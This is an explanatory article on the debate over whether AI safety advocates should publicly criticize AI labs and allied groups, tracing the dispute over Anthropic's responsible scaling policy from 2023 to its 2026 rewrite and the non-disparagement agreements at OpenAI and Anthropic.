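# Should AI safety advocates publicly criticize AI labs and allied safety groups?

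## The parties and the 2023 argument over responsible scaling policies

Many people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe work closely with the companies that build it, by taking jobs there, funding research the companies can use, or helping write their safety policies. Others with the same fear think the companies should stop, and some say so publicly and name the firms and individuals they blame. The two camps have argued since 2023 about whether this criticism helps. Its main target is Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and presents itself as the careful company in the field. The argument began on two specialist forums and by November 2026 had led to a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

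In this field, "labs" are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An allied safety group is a nonprofit, funder or research group that shares the advocates' worry about catastrophe but works with labs or supports their policies.

### Who is involved

Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first. They justify building a technology they warn about partly by the "race to the top", the idea that a careful company at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their standards. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was for many years the largest funder of AI safety work. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. A team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked out the idea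 of a responsible scaling policy with Karnofsky in 2023, and that team is now a separate nonprofit called METR.

The critics are a mixed group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, is the oldest organization in the field, and its leaders want to shut down frontier AI development. Connor Leahy runs Conjecture, a London AI company. Andrea Miotti, formerly of Conjecture, runs ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that started in 2023, organizes protests for an international pause. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is harder to classify as a critic. In May 2023 it persuaded the heads of the leading labs to sign a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, but in 2026 it organized the statement against Anthropic.

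Most of the arguing happens on LessWrong, a forum run by Oliver Habryka's organization Lightcone, and on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Lab employees post on both, so critics and the people they criticize often comment in the same threads.

Critics of a lab are addressing a company that can delay a product or change a policy. An allied safety group, such as a funder or research nonprofit, has no model to hold back, but it can lend a lab its credibility or withhold it. Critics therefore usually fault allies for what they endorsed or for what they believed and didn't say, and the criticism quickly turns personal.

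### From polite requests to confrontation

A short EA Forum post shows how hesitant early public criticism of Anthropic could be. Joseph Miller's *Dear Anthropic people, please don’t release Claude* appeared before Claude's launch, which Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) dates to March 2023. The post asked what a public release was for. Miller thought it would only feed an arms race, and that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, Anthropic should say so. Miller then deleted most of the post, admitting to not liking it either, but kept the request in the belief that someone needed to make it. One commenter doubted that the post was needed, since people at Anthropic were probably already weighing the point. Another disliked the post but wanted somebody to write a fuller one, because newcomers tended to trust Anthropic by default for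 its links to effective altruism.

Some views at the time were blunter. *Anthropic*, Matuschak's (2023) page of notes on the company's safety plan, records a comment by "Oliver at Lightcone", evidently Habryka, who thought the plan came down to being the good guys with a seat at the table. He also said he could judge the character of Anthropic's leaders only slightly better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier.

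The parties split openly in October 2023 over responsible scaling policies. One reason was fear that it would soon be too late to object. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a LessWrong dialogue from that autumn, the more skeptical of the two speakers said that most people working in AI safety already worked for the companies building AI. The speaker feared that within a few years, so many careers would depend on good relations with labs that withdrawing an endorsement would have no effect. Anyone who held that view had to object early, before the evidence was in. The other reason was concern about labs' financial incentives. Anthropic had just taken large investments from Amazon and Google, and a commenter on the EA Forum wrote that $4 billion from Amazon was a big incentive to decide that a model was not yet dangerous.

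Later events made the criticism harsher. Many people had understood from conversations with staff that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. People still dispute whether Anthropic ever promised this, since the evidence is mostly private conversation. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 and advertised it as outperforming its peers. *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?* (Riggs, 2024) tried to collect the arguments then circulating about whether the release had done harm. By May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 came out, the EA Forum had a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Another post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, asked staff to resign.

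### How a responsible scaling policy works

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a voluntary document in which a lab states which safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models. "Scaling" means training ever larger models with more computing power. Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023.

1. The lab names a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.
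2. It evaluates its models against that threshold at set intervals. From 2024 Anthropic did so after every fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements.
3. If a model crosses the threshold, stricter safeguards become mandatory. Anthropic grouped them into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 includes filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.
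4. If the safeguards are not ready, the lab stops. In the 2023 text Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until it could comply.

The pause is mainly a threat that gives labs a reason to start on safeguards early, since a lab that builds them in time never has to stop. Anthropic took the first three steps in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model fell below the weapons threshold. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution and did not pause.

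Two features of the design mattered later. First, Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but not ASL-4, though it promised to write the ASL-4 evaluations before it trained any ASL-3 model. Second, the commitments could be changed or set aside. Anthropic's board could amend the policy. In its introductory post, METR also suggested that a developer might keep scaling if rivals were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it told its staff, board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

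### The exchange of October 2023

Leahy and Gabe, writing from Conjecture, aimed the harshest attack at allies. They said they kept meeting safety researchers, investors and politicians who thought it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people in all areas). These people believed that stopping was infeasible, so one should advocate what is feasible and be tactical about the rest. Leahy and Gabe called this lying whenever it predictably leaves others with false beliefs. Their newest example was RSPs, which they said safety people endorsed far more loudly than they voiced their private view that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop now.

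They also described the damage, saying that politicians and companies kept telling them they were a minority voice and that most of the safety community accepted continued scaling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used the RSP to portray a moratorium as the extreme of an extreme position, while ARC called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". They accused Christiano of "the loudest silence". They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to issue a press release saying that AGI progress should stop and that there was otherwise more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

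The post's score on the EA Forum fell below zero. In the most popular reply, a commenter pointed out that someone can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, so long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the labs' safety teams believed the proposed sentence, and worried about "accusations that genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty".

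The charge of concealment fits the most prominent defenders badly. On the same day and the same forum, Christiano wrote that pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world, but that he found the current risk low enough to defend continuing, given a good enough plan for detecting danger. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him, and worried that people might mistake his not campaigning for a pause for opposition to one. Still, both statements appeared in long forum posts that few legislators would read. Leahy and Gabe's complaint about emphasis is stronger than their complaint about lying, and METR edited its introductory post to make the point clearer after critics asked.

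Siméon Campos, who works on AI safety standards, called the policies "risk management done wrong". In other dangerous industries, he argued, a company first sets the acceptable level of risk as a probability. American regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. The company then searches systematically for what could go wrong, estimates how likely each failure is, and adds safeguards until the total risk falls below the limit. An RSP instead starts from a few warning signs, such as a model passing a test of weapons knowledge, and contains no figure for the remaining risk. Campos had asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system, and several answers lay between 1% and 5%. This was an informal poll of people he knew, so it is better evidence of how much the parties disagreed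 than of the danger. He also objected to the exception for developers facing reckless rivals, which he named the "white knight clause", because every lab thinks it is the good one and would feel entitled to use it.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing for himself, defended RSPs from a pro-pause position. He thought pause campaigners had no coherent policy because they could not tell a government what should trigger or end a pause. An RSP specified both, so he called RSPs "pauses done right". Researchers could already test for dangerous capabilities, but his plan also relied on someone inventing tests that could show a model to be safe, and on governments then making the scheme compulsory. One critic replied that he was defending an ideal RSP, while the one Anthropic had published was much vaguer. The critic also feared that regulators would copy a framework that lets companies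 scale until someone proves danger, instead of requiring the companies to prove safety.

Christiano's support for RSPs depended on how they would affect regulation. He thought very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, but that the remaining risk would still be far too high to rely on voluntary action. He argued that a published policy gives governments a working practice to build on and gives outsiders something specific to criticize and press labs on. He said he would have had serious reservations if he had expected RSPs to make regulation harder. Changes to Anthropic's policy needed only the board's approval, and he wanted independent oversight of them as well.

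Karnofsky saw RSPs as a compromise. People who think catastrophe is remote and people who think it is close could both agree to stop if certain dangers appeared, and he expected that broad agreement to make regulation easier to pass. Campos objected that a compromise made only with people less worried than oneself leaves out those who are more worried. Karnofsky accepted that description of his approach, and thought progress was most likely to come from working with people who wanted less caution.

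The skeptic in the LessWrong dialogue made the most precise criticism, which was that Anthropic's policy was an IOU because its decisive part, ASL-4, was still unwritten. The other speaker, who was friendlier to RSPs, gave about 60% odds that Anthropic would fill in ASL-4 within two years if ASL-3 had not been triggered by then. The skeptic roughly agreed with that estimate but feared the other 40%, in which the policy would have quieted Anthropic's critics and then come to nothing.

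Anthropic took most of this criticism because it had published its policy, while OpenAI had not yet released a version for critics to examine. One of the RSP's firmer critics acknowledged this and gave Anthropic credit for speaking up. Nate Soares of MIRI gave every company an F but noted that some of the Fs were much higher than others.

### What happened to the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do separately from what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The company wrote of the second, more demanding set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can already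 make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests had not produced clear answers. Models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also left the matter ambiguous.
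- Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety legislation had gone nowhere.
- The safeguards for the higher levels looked impossible for one company. The research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," according to Futurism.

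Karnofsky (2026), who had led the rewrite, gave its fullest defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He credited the old policy with real gains, above all in making models harder to trick into helping with weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. His main complaint was that when an unfavorable finding would oblige the company to stop, he felt enormous pressure to find that a model lacked the dangerous capability. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure. He also expected that a company that paused alone would seem to be crying wolf and would help its rivals recruit and raise money.

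Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable and that dropping it was right, but he objected to how Anthropic had used it while it was in force. According to his account, which the blogger thezvi collected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Habryka also pointed to a 2023 thread in which Hubinger told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and called such doubts lazy. Hubinger answered that he had described what the text contained and had never claimed that it could not change. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "commit", which Hubinger had used himself. Karnofsky's record is better. Before the change, he had discussed escape clauses and put his hopes in regulation, and Habryka exempted him from the complaint.

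The critics of 2023 were right on their central point, that the promise would not hold once it became hard to keep. Campos was also nearly right about the reason. Anthropic cited less careful competitors, though it rewrote the policy and never formally invoked an escape clause. It also mostly failed to fill in the parts of the policy it had left for later. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's evaluations before reaching the level below, and in 2026 it described the higher levels as still largely undefined. Late in 2023 a prediction market gave a 35% chance that the security commitments would force a pause of at least a month. By April 2026, thezvi reported, Habryka's market on a forced pause stood near zero. In July 2026 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that outside reviewers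 for the Future of Life Institute's scorecard had found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Some later claims to have been right are harder to check. Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been right to call the RSP empty. A LessWrong reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to do so, but asked where he had said it in advance.

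The defenders' forecast about regulation was half right. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like RSPs as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules, which make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. But Karnofsky says nothing that has passed comes close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. Hubinger now says people should put less weight on his 2023 argument, because it depended on regulation that has become extremely unlikely. Christiano claimed that RSPs would help regulation more than they hurt it, and the laws that passed are consistent with that but don't prove it. Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP doesn't settle Leahy and Gabe's accusation either, since a company's abandoning a policy is little evidence of what its outside endorsers privately believed three years earlier.

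The largest open question is what the effort spent on RSPs would have achieved elsewhere. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into plans built on conditional commitments. He called this a huge waste and would have preferred that people argue directly for slowing down. One commenter who had taken the other side in 2023 conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine". METR staff disputed how much talent their organization had absorbed. A defender of the RSP project drew the opposite lesson from the same three years. He said that political appetite for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he hoped, and that this counted even more heavily against demanding an immediate pause.

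## The case for public criticism and the case for restraint

The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Scott Alexander, a blogger who argued in autumn 2026 against telling labs to stop on their own, supports a global pause in AI development. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, thinks a wiser world would not yet let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence. They disagree with the critics about what to do while there is no global pause, and about whether attacking the most safety-minded lab makes one more likely.

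### Acting on one's stated beliefs

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that Anthropic does not behave as its leaders' own views require. The heads of AI companies regularly admit that superintelligent machines might well destroy humanity, he notes, and their excuse for building them anyway is that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares is not sure whether that excuse is good enough, but he is confident that anyone who relies on it also takes on a duty to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances".

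His example is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

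For Soares, then, acting on the belief would mean trying to end the race that serves as the excuse. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger has said Anthropic could put an urgent, plainly worded warning on its front page, ask readers to write to Congress, and screen its own posts for any that suggest business as usual. A LessWrong commenter wanted the company to hire professional negotiators to work full-time on a deal among labs to slow down, and guessed that a real attempt at coordination had perhaps a 10% chance of working. Another commenter put the chance at 1% or 2% and worried about antitrust law.

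One reply is that Amodei doesn't hold this belief. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safety measures labs could adopt, thinks Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) below 5%. Amodei's best-known figure, 25%, is for things going "really, really badly", and Alexander thinks Amodei sees a high risk of outcomes like permanent dictatorship. Someone who fears the wrong people controlling AI more than AI escaping control has a reason to keep a trusted company ahead. But even a few percent is an enormous risk to impose on everyone, so the lower figure weakens Soares's argument but doesn't remove the duty he describes.

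In his own reply, Alexander objects to the consequences of what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the demand that worried labs stop and worried employees quit whatever their rivals do. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, summarized the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). In Alexander's Plan A, the world agrees to pause. Plan C covers every case in which it doesn't, and in those cases it helps to have companies whose people take alignment seriously. Alexander thinks Plan A is better but unlikely, so he expects many of the good outcomes to happen under Plan C, which he thinks SURA would wreck.

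Mowshowitz called this Alexander's strongest point, but he still expected reasonable versions of SURA to help under either plan, though he was unsure. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), accusing Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a lab stops its capability research (work on making models more powerful) on terms it sets itself, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Alexander's objection is much weaker against this plan, because the worried staff keep their jobs and the lab can start competing again. Irving also doubted that companies would find it easier to promise a pause only if their rivals paused too, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which companies seldom do.

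### Moral cover

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, objects to cooperation itself, arguing that people who work with labs give them moral cover. A company that employs people known for worrying about AI risk looks responsible to outsiders, who can't easily check whether those employees have changed anything.

Carlsmith raised the same worry about his own move to Anthropic. He wrote that safety people who join a lab may signal more endorsement than they feel and so encourage "wrongful amounts of trust" in it. To counter this, he said exactly how much he endorsed. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He also thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He admitted that taking the job did send a signal, since he would be less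 comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors.

Few outside critics have written anything harsher about the company than Carlsmith's essay. But many more people will hear that a respected philosopher of AI risk went to work there than will read the essay, and he accepts that some of this is inevitable. His candor answers the charge that he personally misleads anyone, though it does much less to offset the legitimacy that his name and job give the company.

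Others defend cooperation by comparing the labs. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* says it was wrong to single out Anthropic, as its writer once did because Amodei was building superintelligence despite putting the risk of near-extinction at about 25%. It now favors Anthropic, then Google DeepMind, for capabilities engineers who can't be talked out of the work, because both have safety teams and a better safety culture. This may be good career advice, but it doesn't answer Elmore's objection, because the best of several dangerous companies also has the reputation that provides the most cover.

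### Funders and silence

Oliver Habryka argues that the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy discourages people from speaking freely. Open Philanthropy's main source of money was Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. In his most detailed account, the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, he said, even a good project with little reputational risk needed that low risk to be obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If that is right, any group hoping for a grant has a reason to avoid public fights, including fights with labs.

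Habryka knows the funder well, but he also has a grievance, since his own organization lost this funding. The podcast's hosts called the episode one-sided and said they had invited Open Philanthropy to respond. Separately, Habryka complained that the funder avoided policy work even slightly right of center, which he attributed to Moskovitz's Democratic politics rather than to conflicts of interest. The evidence that ties to labs in particular shaped the grants is weaker. One LessWrong commenter had heard that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund AI advocacy because it wanted to stay on good terms with the labs, but presented this as a rumor.

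Some people defend Open Philanthropy as a funder. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a staff member explained which policy work it would support. One commenter there thought it unfair to criticize donors for declining to fund work that conflicts with their values, but added that a funder this important should be open about what it won't fund. Shlegeris, who talks regularly with the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, says he has never felt any pressure from them to play down his concerns.

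Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar claim about the center's November 2026 statement against Anthropic. He said some groups privately agreed with it but feared for their relationships or funding. He named no group and described no threat, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone faced a real penalty. People can censor themselves without being threatened. But a group might also agree with a statement and decline to sign because it thinks signing is bad tactics, and Hendrycks's account doesn't distinguish that from self-censorship.

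Under the terms on which Carlsmith joined Anthropic, the company must approve what he publishes about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the company's communications staff informed of his plans. He also expected social pressure to matter, and said he would not consider it his duty to object every time Anthropic did something he disagreed with. Financial dependence may also extend beyond employees. An EA Forum writer noted in 2026 that the outside groups Anthropic once wanted as overseers would apparently soon rely on money from its own people.

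### Influence from inside or nearby

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris makes the case for working close to labs without joining one. He separates "radicals", such as PauseAI and MIRI, who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, from "moderates" like himself, who look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt. He agrees with the common criticism that moderates grow too friendly with labs, but thinks the benefits of an informed audience outweigh this. Lab employees notice when he bluffs and attack the weak steps in his arguments. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them. Activists have to catch the attention of people who know little about AI, and he finds that many activists become sloppy and repeat slogans. He doesn't claim that this proves the moderates' strategy right, and he thinks working inside a company carries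 substantial risks to one's judgment.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds moderate. He cited two pieces of work from Open Philanthropy, a forecast that put the median date for AGI around 2050 and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Other commenters showed that he had misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's report, and he accepted the correction. One also pointed out that Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs. The distinction is fair, though strategies and beliefs can be hard to separate in practice. Carlsmith has since moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view. A PauseAI volunteer partly agreed with Shlegeris, admitting that activists struggle to have a real two-way conversation with lab staff. But the volunteer denied that activists ignore detail, and described a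 campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks labs can do useful things that outsiders can't. They can set an example in testing for danger, credibly share evidence of it and support regulation, all of which could help bring about the restraint he wants. He also hoped to improve the document that describes how Claude should behave. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic, so he judges the company good on balance, though with less confidence than he would like. He can foresee a time when it should drop out of the race even if no other lab does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

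Amodei's race to the top is the same idea applied to a whole company. As Karnofsky describes it, a careful lab develops safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Its reputation attracts recruits, which pushes other labs to behave better to compete for staff. And because it has powerful models of its own, it can tell the world what they do. The LessWrong writer CA23, whose *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed, still accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success brings influence over policy. CA23 thinks the real plan is to reach the most capable AI that Anthropic can control and then spend its lead, which on present trends would be less than a month, on alignment research.

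Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, has given the most developed answer to the theory in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and quit about three months before publishing the letter. It accepts that the company's motives are sincere and argues that those motives cause the trouble. If you believe Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead becomes a moral duty, and almost any compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easy to justify. Zarkesh writes that the company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually thought it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

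Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's reason for staying at the front undermines the trust that any agreement to slow down needs. Anthropic says that nobody else can be relied on to lead, which gives it a standing reason to think badly of OpenAI and China. Zarkesh praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text and a possible basis for agreed limits, and feared that Anthropic would find reasonable-sounding objections to any such scheme. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did raise objections, including that the measure is easy to game. But he also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, which is more than Zarkesh's letter would suggest.

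The letter also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. One person's account can't show how fast the race would have gone without the company, but it does explain why good intentions don't keep a lab from racing. The race-to-the-top theory doesn't readily solve this problem, because it only works if a lab stays near the front.

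### Whether critics describe people accurately

Advocates of restraint also complain that public critics misreport what their targets think. This complaint was at issue in a 2026 argument on X and LessWrong between Bensinger, Alexander and Shlegeris. Bensinger had written that Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" held strange and perverse views. He said they would plan only for dangers that today's systems already show, and that they played down their worries to gain influence. He also said they wanted proof that alignment was intractable before slowing down, yet assumed without proof that governments could not coordinate.

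Shlegeris thought the claim about planning was a reasonable account of Amodei and Kaplan, and the one about proof somewhat fair as a description of Anthropic. He rejected both as descriptions of the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who had tried for years to think misalignment through in detail. He didn't think the claim about playing down fit either group, and he advised readers to put very little trust in Bensinger's reports of other people's beliefs. Habryka objected that Shlegeris had picked the wrong people, since almost none of them still worked at the funder. Habryka found the description reasonably accurate for Anthropic's leadership, and his best guess was that it also fit the heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

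Bensinger then apologized for blurring the groups together and for mixing his criticisms into his summary of their views, but he still objected to Anthropic's emphasis. He wanted people to judge the company by its average statement, giving more weight to the statements it tries to make more visible, so a frank number given on stage would count for little. He quoted Amodei telling lawmakers about the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", even though Amodei expected very powerful AI within years. Alexander answered that Amodei and Karnofsky had warned of the danger many times but had never called the situation hopeless, because they didn't think it was. Bensinger replied that he had never asked them to call it hopeless.

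On this evidence, the people who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy did not hide their worry, and Bensinger was wrong to include them in his criticism. Amodei may have little worry about misalignment to hide, and Shlegeris considers that lack of worry a serious error. The complaint about emphasis still stands, much as Leahy and Gabe's did in 2023. Carlsmith's essay makes that complaint harder to dismiss because it shows how plainly someone at Anthropic can describe the danger.

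### Private persuasion

Shlegeris makes most of his harsher remarks privately, to the people who need to hear them, so he doesn't have to consider how strangers will take them. Alexander thinks attacks could do lasting harm, because Amodei could become a full ally if events prove the worriers right, or "a true enemy if we pre-emptively alienate him". A commenter under Shlegeris's essay thought Yudkowsky's angry tone failed to persuade the people he was arguing with, put off onlookers, and made those already inclined to pessimism more certain.

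Bensinger replies that many milder conversations over the years produced no serious reckoning. When MIRI voiced doubts about OpenAI in private, others told it that supporting Sam Altman and Elon Musk was crucial because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was untrustworthy. Another LessWrong commenter thought friendship was the deeper problem, since the better you know people, the harder it is to see that they are doing harm. Private persuasion is also difficult to audit, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an adviser has changed a lab's plans or is being politely ignored.

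Neither side has measured any of this. In at least one case, the argument over Bensinger's post, a harsh public attack did not harden everyone's position. Bensinger withdrew part of what he had said, and Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. But they were arguing as individuals in a shared community, and a company with investors and lawyers may react differently.

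### Where the two sides part

The choice between criticism and restraint depends heavily on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. Soares and Yudkowsky believe they are much harder, so they think a better safety team at the leading lab changes little. Shlegeris accepts this reasoning and says that anyone who thinks his easily implemented measures are useless obviously shouldn't spend time promoting them.

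They also disagree about whether a pause is achievable. Alexander thinks it probably won't happen, and Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on it entirely. Bensinger calls international coordination hard but perhaps doable, and complains that Amodei's dismissal of a deal with China could be self-fulfilling. Zarkesh has a similar worry about distrust between labs. If Bensinger and Zarkesh are right, the chance of a pause depends partly on what Anthropic says about it, which gives critics a reason to contest its statements in public.

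Writers also disagree about whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Alexander imagines that without it, the race would be among xAI, Meta and OpenAI, none of them with a serious alignment team. He thinks the extra couple of years gained would have been worth little, because people would have recognized the danger correspondingly later. Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race and finds its net effect hard to justify. Bensinger distrusts the comparison because people once made the same case for OpenAI. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and Carlsmith, who works at the company, says he is unsure whether its existence makes the world better off.

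Few advocates of restraint want critics to stay silent. Shlegeris has publicly called Amodei's view of misalignment indefensible, and he describes the labs as full of intelligent, often well-meaning people who are nonetheless "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". He and others object to sweeping accusations and guesses about motive. One LessWrong commenter, responding to a long list of charges against Anthropic, said that holding the company to account was valuable but that the post had mostly spread a "miasma of distrust". The commenter would have preferred fewer charges, each with solid proof that Anthropic had broken a clear standard.

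## What public criticism has changed at the labs

Public criticism has made a lab reverse course at least once. In May 2024 a journalist exposed the contracts OpenAI had used to silence departing staff, and OpenAI gave them up within a week. In four other disputes between 2024 and 2026, the effect was smaller or harder to trace.

### Non-disparagement agreements

OpenAI had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticize the company, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper (quoted in Willison 2024).

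Piper's story ran in Vox in mid-May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the threat to cancel former employees' vested shares. Vox then published leaked company papers with his signature, and Business Insider reported that the new story cast doubt on his denial. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the agreement was mutual, and removed the clause from its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Altman said the company had already been fixing its paperwork, but it did not release former employees from the agreements until after the leak.

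On June 4, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Six withheld their names. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold labs to account. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it focuses on illegal acts and much of what worried them was not yet regulated. They asked labs for four commitments:

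- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risk after other channels have failed

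That summer, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he knew from private information that Anthropic had offered at least one employee money to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that such terms had been standard in the company's severance agreements, but that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1. He said former staff were now free to say that they had signed, and the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

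McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, because the ones he had seen plainly forbade disclosure. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic in 2022 and had signed the Right to Warn letter, confirmed that his agreement explicitly forbade disclosure. But he thought McCandlish might not have known about it, and he didn't think Anthropic had acted that badly. Anthropic then said it was not denying that secret agreements existed, and it released Nanda from his agreement completely.

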